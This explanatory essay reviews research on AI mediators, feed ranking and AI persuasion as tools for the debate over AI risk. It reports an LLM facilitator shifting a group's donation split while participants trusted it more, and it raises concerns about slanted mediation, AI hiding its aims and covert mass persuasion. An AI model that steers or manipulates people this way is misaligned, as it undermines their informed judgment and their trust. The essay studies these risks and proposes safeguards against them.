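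In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants fell into two groups but agreed on most statements. But rules for chatbots are a much easier subject than extinction, and a vote doesn't reveal why someone disagrees. Tessler, Evans and colleagues likewise argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that tools built on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind them. For example, a campaigner could vote for incident reports because she expects them to justify a pause, while an accelerationist could vote for them because he expects them to show that a pause is unnecessary.

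### Changing the feed

The largest independent test of different ranking rules ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage. The other three added, respectively, reliable news, posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.

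Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the five alternatives, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. On a broader index of hostility, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, which suggests that a company could adopt one of these alternatives without losing many users. But participants reported somewhat worse experiences, and their news knowledge and empathy for the other side didn't improve.

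Only two of the alternatives individually reduced hostility significantly: the one that also ranked insults and outrage lower, and the one that added news. The one closest to bridging in the strict sense, which predicted what both parties would value, did not significantly reduce hostility. With around 1,400 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also covered only desktop computers, and companies and campaigners had no reason to change what they posted. If a platform adopted one of these rules for everyone, writers might adapt to it, and the effect could be larger.

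Researchers working with Meta tried chronological feeds, fewer shared posts and less content from like-minded sources, and none of these changed political hostility. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved polarising posts down people's feeds on X for ten days, which reduced the gap in warmth by 2.1 degrees. The experiments suggest that which posts a feed moves up or down matters more than whether an algorithm orders it.

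The research measured hostility between political parties, so nobody knows whether the same rules would make accelerationists and safety campaigners less hostile to each other. Ranking posts lower for moral outrage also has a drawback in the argument about AI. Software that recognises outrage by its wording could bury an illustrator's complaint about stolen work, or an engineer's warning that her employer is hiding a dangerous fault, while leaving a company's calm denial in place.

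### The Habermas Machine

AI can also write the text that people are asked to agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", a set of language models trained at Google DeepMind to act as a mediator and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Most of the test groups had five members, and members never spoke to one another directly.

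Suppose five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on whether governments should pause the training of larger AI models. One language model reads all five opinions and drafts, say, 32 possible group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each of the five would rank the drafts. The software then counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election.

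The participants rank the best drafts themselves. Each then writes a private critique of the winner. One might object that it leaves out China, and another that it makes extinction sound like a fantasy. The models use the critiques to write new drafts, the group ranks those, and everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 of the groups, a sixth participant was trained to act as mediator and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. That margin is modest, and the mediators were amateurs who could not revise their statements because this comparison left out the critiques.

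People also moved closer together. In the first of the three main sets of groups, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge. Opinions showed signs of converging even when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from a good joint statement, whoever writes it. Minorities kept their influence on the text. They made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and their views had a weight of about 29 percent in the first statement and 36 percent in the revised one. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

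The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to mirror the British population. Participants' views moved somewhat in a common direction on five of nine questions, including prisons and asylum, but not on Brexit. The Brexit result suggests that the machine may also fail to move people with settled views about AI.

### What later studies and critics add

Nobody appears to have repeated the main experiment independently. The most similar test from the same company is less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide a real charitable donation. In some rounds, a language model joined the five-minute chat to help the group agree. It didn't significantly change how much they agreed, but people preferred having it there. Many said it made the discussion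 more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was just as unequal with it. The models also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points.

Unlike in the Habermas Machine study, the groups talked live, used ordinary chatbots with special instructions, and already had a reason to agree, because agreement gave them more say over the donation. These differences mean the result doesn't refute the earlier one. But it does show that participants' satisfaction is a poor test of a mediator, since they trusted the process more in the conditions where it steered them.

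AI mediators may be better suited to disputes between two parties. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) found that AI mediators reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trade-offs than novice human mediators did. The evidence that they also helped people reach better deals was only marginally significant.

Other critics object to aiming for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* reports that the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect people trusted the machine because they thought it more objective than it was. Its designers had to choose how to train the models and count the votes, and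 different choices could have produced different winners.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared view. For AI risk, describing the disagreement is more useful. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 25 percent could both endorse "AI carries serious risks that deserve attention", and neither would learn anything. A better mediator would look for a sentence that both accept as an accurate description of their disagreement, such as "We disagree about whether safety tests can keep up with more capable models."

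### A mediator with a stake

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and its parent company would lose money if governments paused AI development. An assembly that used the machine to discuss a pause would be asking an affected company to draft its conclusions. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that slanted statements had changed people's minds and found none, but they studied subjects such as childcare, in which Google had no obvious interest. Some participants would also object to any AI mediator, whoever owned it, because they fear that advanced AI systems may hide their aims.

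The same technology is also very effective for deliberate persuasion. In June 2026, a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team included Christopher Summerfield, who had also worked on the Habermas Machine. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far human persuaders moved them, compared with people who chatted about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved them. The coached debaters took part in a second experiment.

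| Human persuaders | Points moved by humans | Extra points moved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

An AI beat debaters who included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. For coaching, they then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

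The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments that support this explanation, in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring a message to the listener. But a detailed claim can be false, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people changed their views but not whether they became better informed. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

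These systems had instructions to persuade, which a mediator wouldn't have. But participants can't see the instructions. A company facing a licensing law could use AI to hold private conversations with millions of voters, and its opponents couldn't answer because they would never see what it said. A rich campaign for a pause could do the same. This would be cheaper than paying influencers by the video and much harder to trace.

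### Safeguards, and a missing test

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose several protections. Participants could see how the machine predicts they will vote and correct its mistakes. A human facilitator could edit its drafts. To include 1,000 people, organisers could divide them into 100 groups of ten, find a joint statement for each group, and then combine the statements in two further stages. Anyone who suspected that their view had been left out could find the stage where that happened.

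These measures mostly guard against error, and more safeguards are needed when the mediator's owner has a stake in the debate. The organisers could publish the mediator's instructions and run the same opinions through models from rival companies. Differences between the resulting statements would show participants where to look for a slant. Each camp could also have a veto over who operates the mediator. If a chatbot answers factual questions during the discussion, the organisers could limit it to short replies that everyone can read, since the chatbot's advantage over the debaters vanished when it was held to human length and speed.

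*Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up so much of participants' time. This would save time but remove most of the benefit for the argument about AI, because an accelerationist who sent a chatbot, for example, wouldn't personally hear the case for a pause.

None of the experiments described here tested a mediator or a feed on people who disagree about AI catastrophe. The Habermas Machine's virtual assembly had no question about AI, and the Polis consultation concerned how chatbots should behave. Researchers could test mediators on this disagreement by recruiting supporters and opponents of an AI pause and randomly assigning mixed groups to an AI mediator, a professional human mediator, or a plain exchange of written opinions. Each participant would then take an ideological Turing test and name the question that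 divides the two sides. The researchers could tell half the AI groups which company had built the mediator and leave the rest to assume it was neutral. If the informed groups trusted the mediator less but understood each other just as well, disclosure would have done little harm.
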